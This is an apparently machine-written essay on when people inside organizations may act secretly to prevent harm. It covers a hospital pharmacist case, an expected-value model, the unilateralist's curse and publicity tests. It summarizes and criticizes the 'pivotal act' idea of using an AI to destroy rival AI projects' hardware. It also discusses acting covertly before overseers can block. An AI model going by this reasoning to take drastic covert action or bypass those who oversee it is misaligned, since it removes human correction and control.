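# Secrecy and deliberation in safety interventions inside organizations

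## The choice between telling possible opponents and acting in secret

People inside an organization sometimes see a serious danger and have some power to act against it, but expect someone to stop them if their plan becomes known. For example, an engineer may want to halt a production line that the plant manager will restart, or two directors may want to dismiss a chief executive who has friends on the board. If they announce their plan and argue for it, the other side has time to correct them or stop them. If they act first and explain later, or never, they keep the chance to act, but everyone else finds out that a few people made the decision without them. AI companies face this choice because a few directors, executives and researchers may learn of a danger before anyone outside does, while the people who can overrule them have a lot to lose from a halt. OpenAI's board gave its chief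 executive, Sam Altman, no warning before it removed him in 2023.

### The people and the standards involved

A *safety intervention* is an act meant to prevent serious harm, such as a quality manager's recall of food that the manager believes is contaminated. The recall counts even if the manager is wrong. A *blocker* is someone who could stop or reverse the intervention if they heard of it in time, such as a sales director who can cancel the recall. The term doesn't imply blame, since the sales director may be protecting a bonus or may have seen test results that the quality manager hasn't. *Fellow decision-makers* share formal responsibility for the decision, as the directors of a company do. The hardest cases involve a fellow decision-maker who is also a blocker, because that person has a right to a say in the act and could prevent it.

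*Deliberation* is discussion in which those responsible hear the evidence and the objections before they decide, as when a hospital committee questions a surgeon who wants to suspend a risky operation. Xiromeriti (2025), in *What is Collective Deliberation?*, describes it as a group's weighing of reasons for and against before it settles a common question. The question must be one that facts alone can't settle, such as whether to close a ward on a suspicion of infection, rather than one like when a train arrives, which can be looked up. On this account, members may exchange private messages, and nobody has to disclose everything. A board that meets behind closed doors is therefore still deliberating. If three of its five directors meet without the other two, they are deliberating as a group of three rather than as the board.

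*Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues, 2018) defends deliberation as a political ideal but accepts that extensive discussion can undermine decisive action on an urgent matter, and that people then reasonably settle for less of it. This concession concerns delay, which is a different problem from an opponent who would block the intervention. An organization might easily have time for an hour's meeting, but that hour might still be long enough for the opponent to block it.

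The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates two senses of legitimacy for states, and the distinction carries over to organizations with little change. *Normative legitimacy* is having the right to act, so that others have reason to respect the act. A ship's captain has it when ordering passengers into the lifeboats. *Descriptive legitimacy* is being accepted by the people whose cooperation the actor needs. An impostor in a captain's uniform has it for as long as the crew obeys. The sociologist Max Weber, who used the word only in the descriptive sense, thought that belief in an authority produced steadier obedience than self-interest or habit. Acceptance therefore matters in practice to anyone whose intervention has to last.

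Being right about the danger does not make an intervention legitimate in either sense. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a state can impose a just order and still be illegitimate if it imposes that order in the wrong way. By the same reasoning, someone can prevent harm through a safety intervention they had no right to make.

### From whom, about what, until when, on whose authority

In *Secrecy at Work*, Costas and Grey follow the philosopher Sissela Bok in defining secrecy as intentional concealment, so forgetting to mention something does not count. They do not treat secrecy as wrong in itself. A hospital does its duty when it keeps patients' records secret, but not when it hides malpractice. *Covert action*, in a similarly broad sense, is action that someone deliberately hides from at least one party who would otherwise expect to hear of it. This covers both a surprise audit and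 a coup, and four questions help distinguish such cases.

An act may be kept secret from its target, fellow decision-makers, an overseer such as a regulator, the people it affects, or the public. Few people object when an auditor arrives unannounced to count the cash, because head office knows about the visit even though the cashier does not. If the auditor hid the visit from head office as well, nobody would be in a position to ask whether the auditor had any right to handle the cash. Secrecy also prevents the people affected from taking precautions against a danger, or against a remedy, that they have not heard of.

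Someone acting in secret can conceal the plan, the act, the reasons or their own identity. American intelligence law and military doctrine have separate words for two of these. DeVine (2022) explains in *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* that, in this usage, a covert operation hides the sponsor, though its effects may be plain to see, while a clandestine operation hides the activity itself. An anonymous letter to a regulator resembles the covert kind, and a quiet change to a product resembles the clandestine kind. Hiding names can even lead people to disclose more, as Costas and Grey point out about anonymous groups, whose members share things they would never share under their own names. Reasons can also be hidden separately, as when a board announces a dismissal but not the grounds for it.

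In a passage that Lee reproduces in *Bok*, Bok argues that people need some control over secrecy to protect their identity, plans, action and property, and that without it they could be neither sane nor free. This is a strong defence of a private person's secrets, but a weaker one for someone who acts with an organization's powers, because that person's plans are partly other people's business.

Concealment may last until the act is complete, until the danger has passed (as with the secret British bank loans of 2008), or permanently. An end date matters because people who know they will have to account for their actions have a reason to act carefully.

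The same intervention can rest on different kinds of authority. The person acting may have only a private conviction, hold an office that includes the power to act, have a superior's approval, or rely on a rule that the organization adopted beforehand. For example, a caretaker may lock a laboratory because the safety rules provide for it, while a visitor may lock it on a hunch.

### Concealment and deception

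*Concealment* means withholding information from someone without leading them to believe a falsehood, and *deception* means leading them to believe one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of a person who does not know the capital of Estonia, who is ignorant, and a person who thinks it is Riga, who is mistaken. Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, also count it as deception to keep someone from acquiring a true belief, for instance by hiding part of the newspaper. Others reply that this only keeps the reader ignorant. The narrower usage has a practical advantage because it distinguishes people who may still look for the answer from people who think they already have it.

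People can deceive without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week. She answers truthfully that her former boyfriend has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but omits that she went out with him the night before. Actions can also deceive, as when someone packs a bag to make a thief think the house will be empty. Whether silence can deceive is disputed. Suppose an employee reads and believes that the chief executive resigned for health reasons, and a colleague who knows that the real cause was mismanagement doesn't correct the belief. Chisholm and Feehan call this deception by omission.

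Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* distinguishes between lying, deception and withholding information, and the moral presumptions about them differ too. Kirkus Reviews noted that Bok's book on lying assumed from the start that lies are wrong unless something excuses them, while her book on secrets made no such assumption about secrecy. A person planning a covert intervention might therefore resolve to conceal information but never to deceive anyone. That resolution is hard to keep once somebody asks a direct question, because the person must then answer, refuse or mislead, and refusing reveals that there is something to hide.

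### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), a study of government that builds on the work of the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, is about whether outsiders know that something is being hidden. Pozen illustrates Scheppele's distinction between shallow and deep secrets with an employee whose boss held a closed-door meeting about her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what anyone said, it is a *shallow secret*, and she can ask about it, protest or start looking for another job. If she has no idea that the meeting took place, it is a *deep secret*, and she can do none of these, however vigilant she is. For that reason Scheppele thought deep secrets presumptively unjust, though some are innocent, such as a surprise birthday party.

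Pozen treats the distinction as a matter of degree. A secret is deeper when fewer people know it, when those people are more alike, and when outsiders know less about what they are missing and find out later. In his running example, the CIA plots to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If the plotters tell a few Justice Department lawyers, the number of people who know hardly changes, but the lawyers' job is to enforce the law, and they may well try to have the plot called off. For someone planning a safety intervention, this implies that telling one person with different duties provides more of a check than telling ten allies.

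Pozen counts a plot to kill someone as a deep secret even if the public learns of it immediately after the killing, because by then nobody can influence the decision. He allows that late disclosure may sometimes be the best option available, but it does not make the secret shallow. Similarly, people who act in secret and explain afterwards let others judge the act and perhaps undo it, but do not give them the say they would have had beforehand.

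Published rules can make a secret shallower in advance. When an organization announces what kinds of things its officers may keep secret, and by what procedure, everyone has some notice even of particular secrets they never hear about. The rules don't give this notice when the conduct is of a kind nobody would have imagined. Pozen observes that Americans in the Second World War knew their government kept military secrets but had no effective warning that it might be conducting radiation experiments on human subjects. How much notice people have also depends heavily on how broadly the secret is described. Every chief executive knows that boards dismiss people, but may not suspect that their own board will do it tomorrow.

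A secret's depth measures how helpless the people excluded from it are, and a secret of any depth may hide something harmless or criminal. The legal scholar Condon complains that writers on secrecy have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that hide illegal government conduct.

### A pharmacist and a suspect batch

In an invented case, a hospital pharmacist notices that three patients have bled unexpectedly after injections of an anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, and that all three doses came from one batch. She suspects that the vials are too strong. The operations director has looked at the same three patients and thinks the bleeding was a coincidence. He wants to keep using the batch because replacement stock is four days away and surgeons would have to cancel operations without it. That evening the pharmacist moves the remaining forty vials from the wards to a locked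 cupboard and tells nobody.

The doctors' ignorance is a bigger problem here than the director's, because a doctor may need the drug at three in the morning and find an empty shelf. If the pharmacist tells the ward doctors and the chief pharmacist but not the director, the doctors can arrange a substitute and the chief pharmacist can check her reading of the three cases. She could also report to the Defective Medicines Report Centre, which, according to the MHRA's *Guide to Defective Medicinal Products* (2026), receives and assesses reports of suspected defects for the British medicines regulator. The centre has no stake in the hospital's surgical schedule. Few people would blame her for not telling the public overnight.

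What the pharmacist hides also matters. If she hides the plan only until the vials are in the cupboard, the director loses an hour in which to object. If she hides the withdrawal itself, nobody will check on the patients who have already had an injection. If she announces the withdrawal but not her reasons, the director may simply order more of the same batch. An unsigned note on the cupboard door would give the reasons and protect her job, but nobody could question her about the evidence. Writing "broken in delivery" in the stock record would be deception, which someone might not forgive even if they forgave her silence. The next pharmacist on duty would also have no reason to avoid the batch.

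If she tells the director at eight the next morning, he will have lost one night and can still argue for putting the vials back. If she waits a week for laboratory results, the surgeons will have cancelled the operations before he has any say. If she never tells anyone and the batch was sound, patients will have lost their operations for nothing, and neither she nor the hospital will learn from the mistake.

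The verdict depends most on the pharmacist's authority. NHS Lothian's *Substandard Defective Medicines* (2024) requires staff who suspect a medicine to inform a pharmacist at once, makes the pharmacist responsible for appropriate action, and calls for even *potentially* substandard stock to be withdrawn. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing defective medicines* makes chief pharmacists responsible for ensuring that such procedures exist. At ward level, TEWV's *Medicines management of alerts recalls reporting* (2021), the policy of an English health trust, tells staff to stop giving the suspect batch, isolate what remains, record the defect and report it, with a pharmacist on call outside working hours. Under rules like these, the pharmacist has the right to remove the vials and very little reason to do so secretly. She can quarantine them openly and leave the director to argue for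 their release.

Suppose that the chief pharmacist had heard her out that afternoon, had the vials tested, found them to be of normal strength and released them. Locking them in the cupboard would then override a decision that the responsible people made after hearing her evidence. She could defend it only by showing that the test was unsound, and acting in secret would prevent her from asking the colleagues best able to tell her whether it was. Or suppose that the director had ordered the chief pharmacist to ignore the bleeding and nobody else with authority could be reached before morning. Withdrawing the vials would then be fairly easy to defend if she hid it only from the director, reported it to the doctors and the regulator, and admitted it at eight o'clock.

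The ward staff will decide whether the withdrawal lasts. If they have heard her reasons and trust them, they will probably leave the cupboard locked while the argument goes on. If they first learn of the withdrawal by finding a false entry in the stock record, they may believe the director instead of her and put the vials back on the shelf.

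## The argument for acting before opponents can block

People who act in secret to prevent a harm tend to reason in the same way, whether or not they ever write the reasoning down. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. The danger is real.
2. If the person acted openly, someone would probably block the intervention.
3. The block would be wrong.
4. Covert action would succeed, and its effect would last.
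5. The costs of covert action are smaller than the harm.

The conclusion is that the person should act covertly, before anyone can block the intervention. The argument needs all five premises, which makes it weaker than it feels. Someone who is 80% sure of each premise, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only about 33% sure that all five are true.

### The premises and the objections to them

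People who raise alarms are often mistaken about the danger. NAVEX (2025), a company that sells systems for reporting misconduct at work, found that public companies substantiated 42% of internal reports in North America, 43% in South America, 45% in Europe and 47% in the Asia-Pacific region. These reports cover every sort of misconduct, and an unconfirmed report isn't necessarily false, so the figures are only a rough guide to how often safety alarms are right. Defenders of covert action can rightly reply that a danger needn't be certain to justify action, since a 45% chance that a drug is too strong is ample reason to stop injecting it. But this reply weakens their premise from "the danger is real" to "the danger is likely enough", so they must also account for the harm done by false alarms.

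Secrecy seems necessary when people expect to be blocked. Ilya Sutskever, then a director of OpenAI, later gave this kind of reason for not telling Altman beforehand. But people can easily conclude too soon that they have to act alone. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) criticizes a similarly structured argument from AI safety. The argument begins with the premise that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could cause human extinction. On this view, if the first group to build a safe version lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe version, so the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. The essay largely accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion, because a company close to AGI would already have surprising capabilities that it could demonstrate to influential outsiders,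 who could then help to regulate the technology.

Inside a company, the equivalent outsider may be an auditor, a regulator or the chair of the board. A person who has approached none of them doesn't yet know that open action would fail. One reader objected that the people the essay criticizes aren't committing a fallacy, since they have considered outside help and don't expect to get any. That seems right, and it makes the dispute a factual one about how particular people would respond to particular evidence.

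Someone who would block an intervention might be right to. When a sales director cancels a recall, the decision is some evidence that the alarm is false, and much stronger evidence if the director has nothing to lose from the recall. A blocker who is wrong about the danger can still have the right to decide. Supporters of acting first can reply that this authority has limits. A plant manager may decide when the production line runs, but may not keep it running by hiding a cracked machine guard from the people who work beside it.

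The fourth premise, that covert action would last, is often the weakest. Secrecy keeps opponents from blocking an intervention in advance, but it usually leaves them with the power to reverse it. A plant manager who would have refused to halt the line can restart it the next morning, and now has a grievance. The person acting also loses the help of anyone who might have improved the plan. Defenders of secrecy can reply that some interventions need to last only until the danger has passed, and that others can't be undone. But making an intervention harder to reverse also makes a mistake harder to correct. If a quality manager burns food that seems contaminated, the sales director can't ship it, but the company also can't recover it if it turns out to have been safe.

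The harms of secrecy are easy to underestimate because they come later and fall mostly on other people. According to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, an organization that merely planned to shut down its rivals by force would have trouble working with outsiders, start to distrust its own new recruits, and feel pressure to act rashly once it had the means. A covert intervention inside a company could do similar damage on a smaller scale. The next engineer to raise a real concern would face managers who wonder what else the engineers are hiding. Defenders can answer that colleagues may learn to trust each other again, whereas a patient's death is permanent. Inaction can also destroy trust if people learn that someone saw the danger and let it continue.

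The comparison in the fifth premise is also wrong. Open action would have had some chance of preventing the harm, so the disadvantages of secrecy should be weighed against only the *additional* harm that secrecy prevents.

### A model of the choice

A simple model, devised for this discussion, makes that comparison explicit. Its values are invented, and *H*, *F* and *T* are losses measured in the same unit.

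| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | chance that the alarm is right | 0.7 |
| *H* | harm averted if the alarm is right and the intervention holds | 100 |
| *F* | cost of acting on a false alarm | 40 |
| *b* | chance that someone blocks a right action taken openly | 0.6 |
| *d* | share of false alarms that discussion catches | 0.5 |
| *s* | chance that a covert action lasts | varies |
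| *T* | cost of the trust that secrecy destroys | 5 |

Suppose the person acts openly. If the alarm is right, the intervention survives with probability 1 − *b* and averts *H*. If the alarm is false, discussion catches the mistake with probability *d*, and otherwise the organization pays *F*. The expected value is:

Open = *p*(1 − *b*)*H* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F*

If the person acts covertly, a right action averts *H* with probability *s*. Nobody has a chance to catch a false alarm, so each one costs the full *F*, and the organization loses *T* in either case:

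Covert = *psH* − (1 − *p*)*F* − *T*

Subtracting the value of open action from the value of covert action gives:

Covert − Open = *pH*(*s* + *b* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*dF* − *T*

Covert action is therefore better only if:

*pH*(*s* + *b* − 1) > (1 − *p*)*dF* + *T*

The left side is the additional harm that secrecy prevents, and the right side is the harm from false alarms that discussion would have caught, plus the lost trust.

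With the values in the table, the right side is 6 + 5 = 11. If a covert action has a 90% chance of lasting, the left side is 70 × 0.5 = 35, so secrecy is better by 24. If that chance is only 40%, the left side is zero, and secrecy is worse by 11. The two options are equal when *s* is about 0.56.

A larger danger doesn't by itself favor secrecy. Covert action can be the better choice only if *s* is greater than 1 − *b*, meaning that a secret intervention is more likely to last than an open one is to get through. People who say the stakes are too high for a meeting have usually not made this comparison. At *s* = 0.4 the two chances are equal, and secrecy is still worse by 11 even if the harm is ten times as large. If *s* were 0.3, a larger harm would make secrecy worse still, because open action would be more likely to prevent it.

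The biggest omission is that the person who wants to act estimates every number alone, and the errors are likely to favor secrecy. Someone who is frightened by a danger and angry with a colleague may overestimate both the chance that the alarm is right and the chance of a block, and give little thought to lost trust. Modest corrections can change the answer. With *s* at 0.9, reducing *p* from 0.7 to 0.45, close to the rates at which companies substantiate internal reports, cuts the advantage of secrecy from 24 to 6.5. If *b* is also 0.4 instead of 0.6, secrecy loses by 2.5.

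In the model, the chance of a block is also unrelated to the chance that the alarm is right, but a well-informed colleague's opposition is a reason to doubt the alarm. The model leaves out the risk that the harm happens during discussion and the risk that an open attempt provokes retaliation. Some false alarms would also do less harm than *F*, because colleagues would discover the mistake and reverse it. The model also omits intermediate choices, such as telling everyone except the likely blocker, which may keep most of the benefit of discussion with a much lower risk of a block.

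### The unilateralist's curse

When one person decides to act alone, others usually could have acted too. Often several people have seen the same evidence, and the person most alarmed by it is the one who acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that this leads to too much action even if everyone involved cares only about the common good.

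Suppose that any of ten people could halt a safe project, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one wrongly halts the project is about 40%. In general, if *N* people each have an independent chance *e* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is 1 − (1 − *e*)^*N*. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* gives the example of ten organizations that each judge difficult interventions correctly 90% of the time. The chance that at least one of them misjudges a given intervention is about 65%.

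Bostrom and colleagues use a richer version in which each person's estimate of an initiative equals its true value plus a random error. People are then more likely to misjudge a slightly harmful initiative than a disastrous one. If the errors follow a bell curve and the true value is one standard deviation below zero, a group of four has about a one in two chance of acting wrongly. Nobody in the model is biased, but the initiative goes ahead if even one person's estimate is positive.

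The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of ten managers can stop a recall, and each independently objects to 5% of the recalls that should go ahead, about 40% of those recalls won't happen. *The unilateralist's curse*, an introduction to the idea, gives the example of a funding proposal that fails because one of ten fund managers disagrees. So people who complain that one objector can always stop a necessary intervention may be right. But acting in secret doesn't solve this problem, because it moves the decision from the most sceptical person to the most alarmed one, whereas a majority vote prevents either from deciding alone.

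To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act or veto alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way is to share evidence and reasons, though that may take too long or reveal dangerous information, and people sometimes still disagree afterwards. Another is for each person to assume their estimate is the most favourable in the group and ask what the initiative would then be worth. In one worked example, where the typical error is 1, a person alone should act on any estimate above zero, each of two people only above 0.54, and each of four only above 1.

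People can also keep their own opinion but follow existing rules or accept a majority vote when deciding whether to act. If they can't communicate, they can choose to act only if they believe that most of those able to act would vote in favour. This imagined vote best suits someone considering covert action, since it doesn't require telling anybody. But it depends on predicting colleagues' views correctly, which is hard for someone who has already decided that those colleagues are obstructive.

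Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most of the officials with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. Under the principle, Ellsberg should apparently have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote could include the wider public, many of whom might have favoured publication, and that people may remember unilateral acts that went well better than those that went badly.

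Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, argues that acting alone has usually benefited society. The examples include Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, the physician who urged doctors to wash their hands. Hornbein adds that loyalty, fear of punishment and conformity already discourage people from acting alone, so adding a principle of conformity would only slow progress. Hornbein chose these examples, so they can't show that acting alone is beneficial on average. The claim that people already face pressure to conform has better support. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) models scientists who want to agree with their colleagues as well as to be right, and finds that this desire can leave the whole community with worse beliefs. The harm is smaller when one option is much better than the other, because people then have more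 reason to break with the consensus.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* allows that if an organization already suppresses too many interventions, the curse may push it closer to the right number. Whether the principle helps therefore depends on the organization. A junior nurse in a strict hospital probably needs encouragement to act, while a director who needs only three colleagues' votes to dismiss an executive may need more restraint. The principle also assumes that everyone wants the same thing. If the people who decline to act are protecting themselves, their inaction is weak evidence about whether the act would be good.

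*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the result holds only for people who act on their first impression. A more careful person would ask why nobody else has acted. Suppose three people each judge correctly 75% of the time, and the initiative is equally likely to be good or bad. One of them favours it, and either of the others would act if they favoured it too. The first person's choice therefore matters only if both others think it's a bad idea, in which case the chance that it's good is 25%. But this reasoning is circular, because if everyone holds back for this reason, nobody can learn anything from the others' inaction. In one stable solution with fifteen such people, each person who favours the initiative acts only about 15% of the time. Even then, the group makes many more mistakes than it would by majority vote. Inaction is also informative only if the others had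 the same evidence and were free to act. Covert actors often have evidence they haven't shown anyone.

Institutions can weaken the curse as well. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three descriptions. Later review can also reduce the risk when someone halts a project and reports it the same day, but it offers much less protection against mistakes in covert action, which often succeeds by avoiding review.

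### Checking the belief that others would block

The belief that "they would block me" is convenient because it lets a person skip an unpleasant meeting, avoid the risk of losing the argument and stay in control. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* argues that people evolved to find reasons why seizing power would serve the group, so feeling that a power grab is righteous is poor evidence that it is. This evolutionary explanation is speculative, but experiments have shown that people form unflattering beliefs about others when those beliefs are useful.

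Di Tella and Pérez-Truglia (2010), in *Conveniently Upset*, put 64 students into pairs after each student had earned ten tokens. One student in each pair, the allocator, could take some of the partner's tokens, up to eight in some pairs and up to two in others. The partner chose, without the allocator's knowledge, between a fair price for everyone's tokens and a low price that came with a private payment. Allocators who could take eight were 40 percentage points more likely to believe that their partner had accepted the private payment, although the partners did not know how much anyone could take. The allocators also guessed how many partners in the whole room had accepted, with a cash prize for accuracy. Those who could take more guessed about 20 points higher, a difference that was only marginally significant in this small sample. The published version, by Di Tella, Perez-Truglia and colleagues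 (2015), also found the effect when there was a prize for accuracy. Taking tokens is very different from recalling a product before opponents can block it, but both give people a reason to think badly of those they are about to deprive of tokens or of a say in the decision.

People also overestimate opposition when they have nothing to gain from doing so. Lees and Cikara (2019), in *Inaccurate Group Meta-Perceptions Drive Negative Out-Group Attributions in Competitive Contexts*, asked American Democrats and Republicans how much the other party would dislike a move that put it at a disadvantage, then compared the guesses with that party's actual answers. Both sides guessed too high. The more dislike people expected, the more they believed the other party was deliberately obstructive. When the move would benefit the other party, the guesses were about right. Ruggeri, Tunte and colleagues, in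 *The general fault in our fault lines*, tested 10,207 people in 26 countries and also found that beliefs about political opponents were too negative. These studies measured attitudes to rival groups, and a colleague who dislikes a plan won't necessarily block it. Still, the findings give someone who already sees the operations department as the other side a reason to lower their estimate of *b*.

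Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that people withheld even suggestions that would help the company because they took it for granted that speaking up was risky. People can hold such a belief for years without testing it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models people who decide how far to dissent by estimating how much an authority will tolerate. Someone who always stays below that estimate will never find out if it was too low.

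The person can test the belief without revealing the plan. The best evidence is usually what the supposed blocker did before. If the operations director has accepted four of the last five requests to withdraw a drug, an estimated 60% chance of a block is hard to justify. The fear is much more reasonable if the director has overruled three pharmacists and one of them turned out to be right. The person can also ask someone who knows the director but doesn't share the alarm to estimate the chance independently. Writing down one's own estimate first helps, since it is tempting to revise it after hearing someone else's.

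Another test is to disclose the danger but not the intended response. The pharmacist with the suspect anticoagulant could ask the director, who already knows about the three patients, what test result would persuade him to withdraw the batch. If he names one, she can try to persuade him openly. If he says that nothing would, her belief that he would block the withdrawal has survived a fair test, and she can report his answer to the chief pharmacist. She should ask face to face. *Ask in Person* reports that people underestimate how often strangers will agree to a request made in person but overestimate it for requests made by email, so an ignored email is weak evidence of a block. Contact may also help her predict the director's response more accurately. Guvensoy (2025) studied three pairs of groups with a history of conflict and found that people who had more positive contact with the other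 group judged its opinion of them more accurately, though the contact may not have been the cause.

Asking a question can also reveal the plan. A director who is falsifying test results may destroy them once somebody asks to see them, and an executive who expects a challenge may dismiss the challenger. In such cases, the person planning to intervene should first secure the evidence, then ask someone the director or executive doesn't control, such as an auditor or a regulator. A person who refuses to consult even someone with no stake in the outcome probably has another reason for secrecy besides fear of being blocked.

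## Whether a secret act can be legitimate

A covert intervention that prevents serious harm may still be illegitimate. Many philosophers judge such acts by a *publicity test*, under which a secret act is legitimate only if someone could publicly defend the act or the policy of permitting such acts. They disagree about which of the two must be publicly defensible, and some philosophers deny that either must be. Experiments can help show whether other people will in fact accept a secret act, but that is a separate question from whether the act is legitimate.

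### Kant's test and the police raid

Immanuel Kant proposed the best-known publicity test in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Under this test, an action that affects other people's rights is unjust if its maxim is incompatible with publicity. A *maxim* is the general policy on which someone acts, such as "I will break an agreement whenever keeping it becomes expensive". Kant reasons that if people have to hide a maxim because everyone who heard it would oppose it, the opposition can only come from the injustice that the maxim threatens to do to everyone.

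Kant describes a ruler who promises to aid another state. If keeping the promise becomes dangerous, the ruler plans to say that he made it as a sovereign but must now act only as an official, who answers to his own state. No other state would ally itself with a ruler who announced this policy, so he benefits from the promise only while his allies misunderstand it. A director who agrees that the whole board will discuss any dismissal, but privately intends to ignore the agreement in serious cases, does much the same.

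Kant also considers whether weaker states may attack a growing neighbour before it has harmed them. He says they may not, because a neighbour that knew of this policy would strike first. This example is closer to a covert safety intervention but less convincing. Announcing the policy would ruin the plan because the neighbour is strong and quick, which has little bearing on whether the attack would be just.

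The standard counterexample to Kant's publicity test is a police raid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) describes an operation against a local mafia that would fail if the police announced the date. A maxim that included the date would therefore fail the test, even though the raid may be just. Kant's defenders can answer that he was testing policies rather than individual acts. The police can publish a policy of raiding suspected criminals without notice once a judge has approved, and still make arrests.

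This answer works for the raid, but Kant's test doesn't specify how general a maxim should be. The philosopher David Luban points out that the more specific a maxim is, the more likely it is to defeat itself when published. Almost any policy passes if its maxim is general enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of courts whose real goal is to keep the peace, but which let people believe the goal is justice because people then accept rulings more readily. Announcing that policy would spoil it, but the courts could safely announce the more general maxim that a public body may sometimes pursue one legitimate goal while letting people think it is pursuing another.

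Someone planning a covert intervention can exploit the same gap. "I will dismiss the chief executive on Friday without telling the chair" fails the test for the same trivial reason as the raid, while "I will do whatever prevents serious harm" passes but permits almost anything. A maxim worth testing falls between the two and should at least specify whom the person may leave uninformed, for how long and on what evidence.

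Luban also suggests a repair. If publicity would defeat a plan, this counts against the plan only when the people who would defeat it have at least partly justifiable grounds. Gangsters who flee a raid have no such grounds, while directors who object to losing a vote that belongs to them have very good ones. In the case of the hospital pharmacist and the suspect anticoagulant, the operations director might block the withdrawal because cancelled surgery also harms patients, which is a respectable ground even if he is wrong about the vials. If he would block it because the supplier pays him, his opposition doesn't count against her secrecy. The repair rightly shifts attention from whether people would object to why they would, but the person who wants to act is badly placed to judge their reasons.

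Kant himself says the test is only negative. Passing it doesn't make a policy just, because someone with overwhelming power has no need to hide anything. A founder who controls most of the votes can announce, without weakening his position, that he will dismiss anyone who raises safety concerns. An employee who wants to stop him may succeed only by surprise. A test based only on whether publicity defeats a plan would therefore favour the strong, which seems to me a more serious fault than the trouble with police raids.

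Kant also had an imaginary, perfectly rational public in mind. People who only imagine an audience can easily imagine a friendly one. Luban's remedy is to make real publicity more likely, because officials who expect to defend a policy in public have a reason to choose one they can defend.

### A public rule for secret acts

The political theorist Dennis Thompson made this idea a condition on secrecy. *People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* reports two justifications he gives for keeping something secret: the secrecy is necessary, and there is "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The first-order secret is the act or information itself. *Second-order publicity* means that the rule permitting such secrets is public, so people can debate, amend or abolish it.

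Suppose a company tells its staff that the security team will send out fake invoices during the year to see who pays them. The staff can argue about the rule beforehand, and may win a promise that nobody will lose a job over a mistake. They then know that some invoices are fake, but not which ones. The team deceives them under a rule they had a chance to contest.

Public bodies sometimes need to hide even the fact that there is a secret. In American law, a *Glomar response* is a refusal to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that such refusals can pass a publicity test if the public has debated the legitimate grounds for them and there are procedural checks on their use. A company could adopt a similar rule for investigations of its executives. It would have to give the same answer when there was no investigation, or the refusal would reveal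 that there was one.

Second-order publicity handles the police raid better than Kant's test does, because it settles how general the maxim must be. The maxim is whatever rule people actually debated, and the debate has to be real. Luban distinguishes several degrees of publicity. At the lowest, everyone can know the rule. At a higher degree, everyone knows that the others know it, and at the highest, people discuss it critically. A clause on page 90 of a staff handbook reaches only the lowest degree. A rule can also be too broad to give any useful notice, as with the wartime radiation experiments.

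Even a good rule needs someone to apply it. If a board may withhold notice from a director "in an emergency", the directors who want to exclude a colleague will decide whether an emergency exists. Somebody outside their group has to be able to check that decision, at the time or soon afterwards. Otherwise, the public has approved a category of secrets but nobody can tell whether a particular secret belongs to it.

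*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches Thompson's defence differently, starting from the idea that political authority is *content-independent*. An order from someone with authority gives people a reason to comply because of who issued it, whatever it contains. A soldier who disagrees with an order still has a reason to follow it. Secret decisions pose a difficulty because people can't defer to a decision they don't know exists. Those who carry out a secret dismissal can respect the board's authority, but the excluded director has no opportunity to do so.

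### Moral rules that work only if people don't know them

Thompson would let people hide acts but not the rules that permit them. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended hiding the rules as well. He was a utilitarian, so he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *Methods of Ethics*, he concludes that it may be right to do something in comparative secrecy that would be wrong "in the face of the world".

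The argument is that someone could be right to lie as long as few people follow the example. One lie might do some good even though widespread lying would be a disaster, just as an army marching over a bridge may break it but a single traveller won't.

Sidgwick compares lying with celibacy to explain why such exceptions need secrecy. Universal celibacy would end the human species, yet people can openly agree that anyone may stay single, because hearing this doesn't weaken the general wish to marry. But people refrain from lying partly because they believe it is wrong, and this restraint fades once they hear that lying is legitimate. Sidgwick therefore thinks the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. Luban calls this "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

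Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory *esoteric* if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to embrace it, where embracing a theory means both believing it and relying on it in decisions. An unannounced audit involves no esoteric morality, because everyone can accept the rule that allows it. An engineer is relying on an esoteric theory if they think "I may bypass the approval procedure, but only because everyone else believes that nobody may."

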